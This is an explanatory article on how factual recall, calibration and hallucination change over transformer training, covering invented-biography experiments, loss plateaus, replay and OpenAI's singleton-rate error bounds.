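# How Factual Grounding and Hallucination Change as Transformers Train

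## What grounding, hallucination and training progress mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Most current models use a design called the transformer. Training gives a model its grampar

Training gives a language model its style and a large stock of facts. The trained model can also produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that lack support in a source the user supplied. Researchers follow both developments by testing copies of the model from different points in its training.

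Researchers ask whether a model becomes more factual as it trains, giving more true answers relative to false ones, and whether this change is gradual or sudden. Small transformers that learn arithmetic sometimes jump from memorising examples to applying a rule, long after they seem to have finished learning, and researchers have looked for a similar jump in larger models.

### How a model learns from text

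A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the input is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" the likely next token is "Charles", followed by "Darwin".

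Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. At one position in a text it is

loss = −log p(the token that actually comes next)

If the text continues with "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. In each training step, the training program averages this loss over a batch of text, calculates how much each weight (an adjustable number in the network) contributed to it, and shifts all the weights slightly to lower the average.

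A model can learn very different things from the same loss. It can learn literary history from "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf" and something about English adjectives from "The room wasn't just big it was enormous". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A false sentence that recurs in the corpus shapes the weights just as a true one does. A model that has learned only that a date or city comes next will still produce a particular date or city when sampled.

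### Attention and feed-forward layers

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts.

Attention moves information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, show why this is needed with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version ending in "too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first and the road in the second, so its vector has to draw on other words. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and each head can follow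 a different relation between words.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets negative values to zero and projects the result back to the original width. Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their output to that position's running vector, called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input.

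A transformer uses both its attention and feed-forward layers to recall a fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the mechanism that earlier studies found. An early attention layer gathers the pieces of a person's name at the position of its last token. The feed-forward layers then use the assembled name like a database key to retrieve stored information about the person. A late attention layer selects the item needed to answer the question and carries it to the position where the answer begins. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the association lies in the weights that connect a "Michael Jordan" feature to output features. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation like this. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact because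 its feed-forward weights do not store it, or because its attention layers fail to gather the name or retrieve the answer.

### Training stages and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, first by fine-tuning it on example responses and then by training it on preferences between responses or on rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for both stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models were then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, with an emphasis on code, mathematics and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text they can handle. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights,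 these three steps took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in such a run. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints together with the training data, so outsiders can test what the model could do at each stage and check what data it had been trained on. Scores across checkpoints need careful interpretation because the weights may still be changing on a plateau, a stretch where a score barely moves. An early pretraining checkpoint may also fail a question because it has not yet learned to answer questions and repeats part of the prompt instead, in which case the failure reveals little about its knowledge.

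### Three meanings of grounding

Factual grounding is agreement between a model's statements and facts it could have learned from its training data. Researchers usually test it "closed-book", without documents or search tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, calls this parametric factuality because the answers have to come from the model's parameters (its weights). A fair test also needs facts that were probably in the model's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to include in their corpora.

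Prompt grounding means basing an answer on information in the prompt, even where it conflicts with what the weights store. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but not grounded in the prompt. One model can also be better than another at answering from a prompt but worse at answering from memory. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36% on answers from a supplied document, while on answers from memory Claude scored 31% and o3 scored 57%.

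*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the word hallucination to output that is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction helps locate the cause of an error, but it is hard to apply without access to the training data, and many benchmarks just check answers against a reference and count the false ones.

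Symbol grounding is different from factual grounding. The term dates to Harnad in 1990 and refers to how words acquire meaning through a connection to sensory and bodily experience. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces how links between words and a described or pictured environment form inside models. This work is more about meaning than truth, because a model can correctly name Paris as the capital of France whether or not its word "Paris" connects to anything outside text.

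### Memorising, knowing and applying a rule

Zucchet and colleagues distinguish memorisation from knowledge. Memorisation is reproducing the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", while knowledge is the information itself, available in any wording. Presenting the fact in a sentence that was absent from training tests for knowledge.

Applying a rule goes beyond memorisation because it yields answers that were not in the training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of equations and tested them on the rest. A network that had only memorised its training equations could only guess at the missing ones, so filling them in reliably required finding the rule.

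Generalisation means performing correctly on either cases or wordings absent from training. These two kinds have different limits. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's date of birth, can't be worked out from a rule, so a model can generalise to new wordings of it only after encountering the fact.

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. In Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on withheld equations took close to a million steps to reach that level. Such a jump is not necessarily a phase transition in the strict sense, which is a change that sharpens without limit as the system grows.

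### Three hallucination rates

Suppose a test has N questions. The model gets R right and W wrong, and leaves U without a usable answer, either because it abstains (declines to answer) or because its output is garbled. Published hallucination rates divide W by different totals:

- Wrong answers over all questions, W / N. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses this rate, and OpenAI's error rate has the same form.
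- Wrong answers over answered questions, W / (R + W). Bang and colleagues use this one.
- Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly, W / (W + U). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use it, with partly correct answers added to the denominator, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, has a similar measure.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions shows how far they can diverge. Checkpoint A comes from earlier in pretraining and checkpoint B from later. The unusable outputs from both checkpoints are repetitions, while those from the post-trained model are abstentions.

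| | Right | Wrong | No usable answer | Wrong over all | Wrong over answered | Wrong over not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 100 | 300 | 600 | 30% | 75% | 33% |
| Checkpoint B | 300 | 600 | 100 | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| Post-trained model | 500 | 50 | 450 | 5% | 9.1% | 10% |

From A to B, the model gives three times as many right answers and twice as many wrong ones. It is slightly more reliable on each attempt, with errors falling from 75% to 67% of usable answers. But it attempts far more questions, so its wrong answers double as a share of all questions.

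The error rate also depends on how the grader treats garbled output. If repetitions count as wrong, the error rate over all questions falls from 90% at A to 70% at B, instead of rising from 30% to 60% as in the table. Şenol's protocol counts malformed output as wrong when the model has to choose an answer, but puts it in a separate category when the model may abstain.

The post-trained model gives 550 fewer wrong answers than B, offset by 200 more right answers and 350 more non-answers.

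Real results differ in the same way. On Bang and colleagues' short questions, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 48% of the answers it gave and GPT-4o in 45%, but the Llama model refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were therefore about 8% for the Llama model and 43% for GPT-4o. The rate over questions not answered correctly can be misread in a different way. Jackson and colleagues' 2025 figure for GPT-5 is 81%, but the model's accuracy was 39%, so it gave wrong answers to roughly half of all questions.

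A hallucination rate can even fall without any change to the weights. Şenol had eleven models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average reached 0.9. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 87% to about 79%, because the models now abstained on 12% of the test. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A lower hallucination rate at one checkpoint than at another is therefore not enough to show that the model has gained knowledge.

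A model's ability to abstain at the right times depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A model with no information about someone's birthday is well calibrated if it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Learning a little about a subject can make it harder to abstain correctly. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

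## How models trained on invented biographies learn facts and false confidence together

A web corpus may mention a person's birthplace many times in many wordings. This makes it hard to tell when a model learned the fact, or whether it has already seen the test question. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Zucchet and colleagues adapted the task to follow learning over time. They found that at the stage when a model learns facts about the people in its training data, it also becomes confident about people it has never encountered.

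### The biography task

In Allen-Zhu and Li's version, each person has a unique name and six attributes. A program picks the date of birth, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, and the employer determines the city where the person works. The program then inserts these values into sentence templates. In one biography, which begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", she spends her childhood in Princeton and studies at MIT. These facts can't be inferred from her name, so a model can answer questions about her reliably only if it has learned from her biography.

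Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know whether a model that can recite a biography can also answer questions about it. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half. When every person had a single fixed biography, the models could recite the text but answered almost no questions correctly, regardless of model size or training time. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data included several differently worded biographies of each person, or versions of the same biography with the sentences reordered.

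To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used nearly linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations to test what information the activations hold. With varied biographies, a probe could read a person's attributes from the activations at the name alone. With a single fixed biography, the information was spread over the other words of the text, and the model did not retrieve it when a question contained only the name. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) later compared training on one biography per person with training on five, using a model with 160 million parameters. With one, the model gave the correct first token for 96% of attributes in the training texts but only 15% in new biographies of the same people. With five, it reached 95% on both.

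Zucchet and colleagues therefore vary the wording and keep some templates out of training. A model might train on "was born in" and be tested on "'s birthplace is". They score only the tokens of the attribute value, so a model gets no credit for predicting the rest of the sentence. Their default model has 8 layers and 44 million parameters, about 700 times fewer than the larger Olmo 3 model. The small size lets them repeat a whole training run many times and change one condition at a time.

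### Three phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues compare the loss on attribute values with a no-knowledge baseline. This is the lowest average loss that a model can reach if it knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. It equals the entropy of the values,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the share of people with value v. When n values are equally likely, the entropy is ln n. Suppose there are 300 equally likely birthplaces. The baseline is then ln 300, or 5.7 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies allow 67,200 dates of birth, for which the baseline is 11.1 nats.

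At the start of training, the loss falls quickly to the baseline as the model learns the templates and the general statistics of the data, such as which cities exist and that one of them follows "was born in". The loss then plateaus near the baseline for a long time, while the model completes every sentence with a plausible value unrelated to the person named. Finally, the loss drops below the baseline as the model learns which values belong to whom. Accuracy on the held-out wordings also rises, so the model can use what it learns outside the training sentences.

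The length of the plateau grows almost linearly with the number of people. If the population doubles and the batch size stays the same, each person appears half as often, so a plateau twice as long gives each person the same number of appearances. This suggests that each person must appear a roughly constant number of times before the model starts to recall facts.

Wang and colleagues observed similar plateaus and described them as grokking. But in Power and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the network had fitted its training examples long before it generalised, whereas a model on the biography plateau has not yet learned the facts in its training examples.

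### How the recall circuit forms

The attention layers change while the loss is flat, which Zucchet and colleagues detected with an attention-patching experiment. They first trained a reference model normally and saved checkpoints during training. They then trained a second model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns (how much each position draws from the others) with those of one reference checkpoint. The second model still had to learn everything else, including the associations in its feed-forward layers. They repeated this with different checkpoints to measure how useful the reference model's attention had become at each point.

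Attention patterns from early in the reference model's plateau gave the second model little help. Patterns from later in the plateau helped it learn the facts sooner, and with patterns from after the plateau it hardly paused at the baseline. The second model received no stored facts from the reference model, so the benefit must have come from where the patterns directed its attention. The patterns became more useful while the reference model's loss was almost flat, which suggests that the attention part of the recall circuit forms during the plateau.

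The feed-forward layers and the attention layers each learn slowly until the other has made progress. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed this dependence in a toy model. Its input is a sequence of T random vectors, and only the last one determines the answer. The model's attention has to learn which position matters, and its weights have to learn how to convert the vector there into the answer. Attention is uniform at first, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what the weights receive, and they improve slowly. Attention cannot improve until the weights have started to, because until then no position is more useful than any other.

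Let w be the progress of the weights and a the lead of the relevant position in the attention scores. Near the start of training they follow

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (√d · T)

da/dt = w / (√d · T)

Each quantity speeds up the growth of the other. The solution for w is sinh(t / (√d · T)), which grows slowly and almost linearly at first, then exponentially. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the time to leave the plateau is proportional to √d · T. In simulations, the plateau's length grew as T to the power 0.99 and d to the power 0.49, very close to the predicted exponents of 1 and 0.5. A standard two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task also had a plateau and a sharp drop, but with different exponents.

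Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a simplified attention model learns facts in a similar sequence. Each input contains a subject such as "France" and a relation such as "capital", hidden among irrelevant tokens. During training, the model goes through a stage in which its output depends only on the relation, so an input with "France" and "capital" would lead it to spread its probability over capitals in general. Nichani and colleagues call this the "hallucination" stage, and it matches what Zucchet and colleagues see on the plateau.

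Wang and colleagues' theory explains the order by how often tokens occur. The words of a template appear in many people's biographies, while a particular name appears in few, so the model's associations for template words settle while those for names are still close to their starting values. Accuracy jumps once the slowest associations have caught up. To check this, they compared a checkpoint from the plateau with one from the end of training. On the plateau, the answers to any one template were more alike, as expected if the model was ignoring the name. This result supports the description of the plateau but does not establish that token frequency causes it. The theory covers a single layer and assumes that stored associations change much faster than attention.

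*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found that slow attention learning also keeps transformers on a plateau in algorithmic tasks, but left open why transformers take so long to learn attention in these tasks.

### Uneven data and a warm-up

The plateau is short when the population is small, which suggests a way to speed up learning. Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making some people appear much more often than others. The model can build its recall circuit on the frequently repeated people and then use it for everyone else. However, the remaining people appear less often, so the model later takes longer to learn their attributes.

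A warm-up schedule reduces that drawback. The model first trains on a subset of the people, which gets it through the plateau quickly, and then on the whole population, so exposure is uneven only during the first stage.

Allen-Zhu and Li had already found a related "celebrity" effect. When the training data included many differently worded biographies of some people, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one.

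The toy model of Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues accounts for the shorter plateau. Suppose that in a share p of examples the relevant vector is always the same one. The plateau length is then proportional to

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating one vector in half the examples makes the plateau about four times shorter. The model learns the repeated vector quickly, so attention settles on the right position sooner, which speeds up learning for all other vectors. The advantage is temporary because repetition slows learning in the long run, and more realistic models may overfit the repeated examples. In the two-layer transformer, repetition still shortened the plateau, but the effect no longer followed a power law.

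### Confident answers about unseen people

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on people who came from the same generator but never appeared in training. No model can know these people's attributes, and the best it can do is give each value its overall frequency. If p is the true distribution of values and q is the distribution the model predicts, its average loss on unseen people is

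H(p) + D(p‖q)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Any rise above the baseline is therefore a measure of confidence that has no basis.

During the plateau, the model's loss is close to the baseline for both known and unseen people. When it begins to learn facts, its loss on known people falls below the baseline. Its loss on unseen people rises above the baseline because it has started to assign higher probability to particular values for them too.

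If the model gives one wrong city out of the 300 birthplaces a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest evenly among the others, the true city gets about 0.001. The loss is then −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, compared with 5.7 for a model that gives every city the same probability.

Counting wrong answers would not reveal this change. When forced to name a birthplace for an unseen person, both models are right about once in 300 tries, so their hallucination rate over all questions is 99.7%. But their calibration differs greatly. If the models abstained whenever their confidence was below 50%, the plateau model would decline every time, while the later one would state a false birthplace in the example above. The plateau model also gives wrong answers about the people in its training data, but without confidence, so only confident error appears together with knowledge. This kind of error is separate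 from the statistical lower bound on errors, which applies even to calibrated models.

The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so a confidence threshold could filter out some of the errors. How well this works depends on how much the confidence ranges for the two groups overlap.

Nothing in training teaches the model to be cautious. Every biography supplies a value wherever the template calls for one, so the training data contains no sentence whose correct continuation is that the value is unknown. Training also doesn't use the loss on people outside the training data.

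The way in which networks store associations may contribute as well. One of the memories that Nichani and colleagues analyse is a matrix that adds up all the stored pairs,

W = Σ u(x) e(x)ᵀ

where e(x) is the vector for an input x, such as a name, and u(x) is the vector for its answer. Multiplying W by the vector for a new name e′ gives Σ (e(x) · e′) u(x), a blend of other people's answers weighted by how similar their vectors are to the new one. Such a memory has no empty result for names it doesn't contain. A known name matches its own entry strongly, while an unfamiliar one matches many entries weakly, which would fit the lower but unjustified confidence in Zucchet and colleagues' models.

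### Adding new people

False confidence may also make it harder to add facts later. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones dropped quickly, before it had learned much about the new ones. Part of the reason may be that confident wrong guesses cause large updates to weights that also store other people's facts. The gradient on a wrong city's score equals the probability the model gave that city, which is 0.7 for the confident guess in the example and only 0.003 when the probability is spread evenly across cities.

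Mixing old biographies into the new training data, a method called replay, reduced the damage in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments but did not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues' theory explains why replay works better than a common alternative, a regularisation penalty on changes to important weights. In their one-layer model, the stored associations move toward the frequencies in the current training text. If that text contains only new people, the old facts eventually disappear. The penalty slows this movement without changing its end point, whereas replay changes the end point by keeping the old facts in the training text.

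Their experiments are consistent with this. A model with 160 million parameters first learned about 100,000 people and then trained on 20,000 new ones. Its first-token accuracy on the original people fell from 95% to 9%, and with the penalty it still ended at about 9%. The experiments also compared several forms of replay in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. In the replay rows below, 10% of the training text was replay.

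| Replay | Old people, first token | Old people, full value | New people, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 95% | 83% | – |
| None | 25% | 5% | 95% |
| Text the model generated itself | 65% | 45% | 96% |
| Two biographies each for half the old people | 83% | 60% | 96% |
| One biography each for all the old people | 94% | 78% | 96% |

The last two rows use about the same amount of replay, so covering more people mattered more than covering some of them twice. Developers who adapt someone else's model rarely have its original pretraining data to replay, so Wang and colleagues also had the model write its own replay text by prompting it with fragments of the new biographies. This preserved fewer of the old facts than replaying the original data did.

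### When other text competes for capacity

Zucchet and colleagues trained their models only on biographies, but in ordinary pretraining, factual text is a small part of a much larger corpus. To study this case, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied both model size and the share of biographies, called the mixing ratio.

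Accuracy jumped when either the model's size or the biographies' share of the training text passed a threshold, with the other held fixed. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had almost zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model saw each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

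Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. Let r be the mixing ratio and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Using one more bit of capacity for a biography lowers the total loss in proportion to r · p. Using it for web text lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because larger models have already learned the most useful patterns. In a small model, web text is always the better use. Once the gain from web text falls below r · p, the biographies become worth storing, and they all do so at the same point because they are equally frequent.

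If the loss on web text falls as a power law of model size M with exponent α, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the web-text loss and measured 1.15 on biographies of varying frequency. With the measured value, a model twice as large can learn facts about 2.2 times rarer.

The theory also predicts that a model may learn more facts from less data. When Gu and colleagues removed half of the 1.28 million people at random, each remaining person appeared more often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the people, but near zero when they kept 62.5%.

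These thresholds differ from the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' runs. The plateau ends with enough training, because nothing else competes with the biographies for the model's capacity. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model below the threshold may be unable, in practice, to learn the facts. The jumps also occur between separately trained models, so a single training run may not show one.

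### How far biographies resemble real text

Real facts are much less uniform than those in the biographies, where names are unrelated to attributes, each attribute has one correct value and, by default, everyone appears equally often. A real person's name often gives some information about where they were born, so even a model that has never seen the person can guess their birthplace better than chance. This makes it hard to calculate a no-knowledge baseline and harder to tell unfounded confidence from a reasonable guess.

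The uniformity probably also makes the transitions look sharper. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps they observed to be less visible in a mixed source such as Wikipedia, where some material is easier to learn, although each fact may still have a threshold. They found some support for this in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 model families. Using Wikipedia page views to approximate how often a subject appeared in the training data, they estimated how popular it had to be before a model reliably answered questions about it. The required popularity generally fell as models grew, following a power law.

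Accuracy rises more smoothly when invented facts are planted in natural text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters that were trained on invented facts during otherwise ordinary pretraining. Their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added a similar amount. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier work in which each exposure to a planted fact produced a small gain that faded unless the fact appeared again. A model that is still learning the rest of its corpus is in some ways like Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuned model, because new text keeps overwriting old facts.

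*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) tracked real facts in a one-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers had labelled every mention of a person, place or thing, so they knew when each fact appeared in training. The model learned and forgot facts throughout training, and learned the largest share in the final interval between tests. It forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. The timing also varied by subject, with facts about countries peaking later than facts about religion. Recall did not begin suddenly at any single point, but the tests were 20,000 steps apart, or about 650 million tokens, so a shared plateau early in the run could have ended before the first test.

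Large models also make guesses similar to the template-based ones of the plateau. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as model size and topic frequency increase. At the bottom of the curve, models produce references with the right form but invented content. A large model can therefore be past this stage for common topics but still in it for rare ones.

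The result on unseen people is harder to generalize to models trained on real text. Real text includes sentences that describe someone's birthplace as unknown or disputed, and a model can learn from them when to express doubt. Zucchet and colleagues' models were trained without such sentences, so their experiment shows that learning facts alone can produce false confidence, but not how much of it remains when the training data includes them.

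## Why rare and unseen facts stay error-prone

The models in the biography experiments became too confident about people who were not in their training data. Better calibration would lower that confidence but would not make the guesses right. In 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved that a calibrated model makes errors wherever it cannot tell facts from falsehoods. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes and includes some "I don't know" answers. *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026), that version focuses on post-training and on tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

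### From writing statements to judging them

A model that writes only true statements must in effect rule out the false ones, so writing should be at least as hard as judging. The proof makes this precise by using the model as its own judge. It needs a few definitions:

- X is a finite set of plausible statements, such as claims about birthdays. V is the set of valid statements in X, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
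- p is the distribution that the training text comes from. It gives errors no probability.
- q is the model's distribution, so q(x) is the probability that the model generates statement x.
- err = q(E) is the total probability that the model gives to errors. This is a hallucination rate over everything the model generates, including abstentions.

Half the statements in the judging test are samples from p. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The judge accepts a statement x if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. Its error rate on this test is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid".

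Let A be the set of statements that the judge accepts. The miscalibration term is

δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

which compares how often the model generates statements from A with how often they occur in text from p. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately, one of which is accepting an error. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), and the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.

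The judge can also reject a valid statement. Let B be the set of all rejected statements. Valid statements from B make up p(B)/2 of the test, and twice that is p(B). The model gives B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this falls on valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

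A hypothetical example with 100 equally common birthdays shows the size of each term. The model has learned 80 of them and has no information about the other 20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| is 36,400. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer for each person, |V| is 200. Text from p always states a date.

| What the model does with the 20 unknown birthdays | 2 · err_iiv | Ratio of valid statements to errors | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
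|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 20.00% | 0.55% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Gives one wrong date a probability of 0.7 | 20.05% | 0.55% | 14% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| Answers "I don't know" | 20.00% | 0.55% | 20% | below 0 | 0% |

The overconfident model has a weaker lower bound than the first model but is no more accurate. Only the third model avoids errors, and it has the largest miscalibration term.

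### Why a lower loss leaves the errors in place

Training tends to shrink δ because a model with a large δ has an easy way to lower its loss. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, work this out. Multiply the probability of every statement in A by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. If L(1) is the original cross-entropy loss, the new loss is

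L(s) = L(1) + ln(1 + (s − 1) · q(A)) − p(A) · ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is q(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. For the overconfident model in the table, the slope is 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14, so making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. If a model's weights are flexible enough to approximate this rescaling, its δ is zero at a minimum, because otherwise a small change in s would lower the loss further.

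In the example, this pressure would move the overconfident model toward the one that spreads its guesses evenly, which would lower the loss but leave the error rate at about 20%. The loss also penalizes abstention. The third model gives no probability to 20 dates that appear in text from p, so its loss is infinite.

A small δ is a modest requirement. It concerns a single threshold, and overconfidence about some statements can cancel underconfidence about others.

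The argument also assumes that the loss is measured over everything p can produce. Training approximates this when a model sees each text once, but many passes over the same corpus can lower the training loss while the loss on new text rises. The theorem is therefore compatible with the false confidence in the biography experiments, which concerned people outside the training data.

### Facts that appear only once

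To lower the error rate without abstaining, a calibrated model has to lower err_iiv, which means learning to separate true statements from false ones. It cannot do this for an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data. OpenAI estimates how common such gaps are from the singleton rate,

sr = (questions that the training data answers exactly once) / N

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a tiny corpus has ten birthday statements. Five give Einstein's birthday, three give another person's, and two more people have one statement each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

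Singletons are informative because their share is close to the probability that the next example will concern a new fact. If f is the probability that an example states a particular fact, then

expected singleton rate = Σ f · (1 − f)^(N−1)

expected probability of a new fact = Σ f · (1 − f)^N

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − f in each term, which is almost 1 for a rare fact. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

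If 20% of birthday statements in a large corpus are singletons, meaning they appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A calibrated model that has to name a date will get nearly all of these wrong. A model with a good memory can still answer correctly about the singletons. Their share only helps to estimate how many questions will be about missing birthdays.

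OpenAI's formal result covers facts whose answers are random and independent of one another. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. The third term is large unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples, but 18% for a hundred million. OpenAI also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the limit. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, and its error rate is at most about sr. Real models can do worse, because they forget facts and because their corpora contain mistakes. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% implies errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

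Training again on the same corpus doesn't change the singleton rate. New text lowers the rate when it repeats facts that had appeared only once, and raises it when it mentions new people. The premise no longer applies to well-known facts, and OpenAI notes that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

Some classification errors have a different cause and disappear with a better model. OpenAI's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about "he" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1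 spelled the word out and found one. Neither improvement would help a model produce a correct birthday that was missing from its training data.

### Abstention and the scope of the theorem

Vempala told Georgia Tech that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". OpenAI's summary of the same research lists inevitability as a misconception, because a model can abstain. Both statements are consistent with the theorem. A calibrated model cannot avoid errors if it imitates its training text, including the text's tendency to state answers. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated as measured by δ.

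Horokh and Rizzo describe a simple way to encourage abstention, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Kalai's group tried this on the SimpleQA benchmark with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As in Şenol's experiment, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

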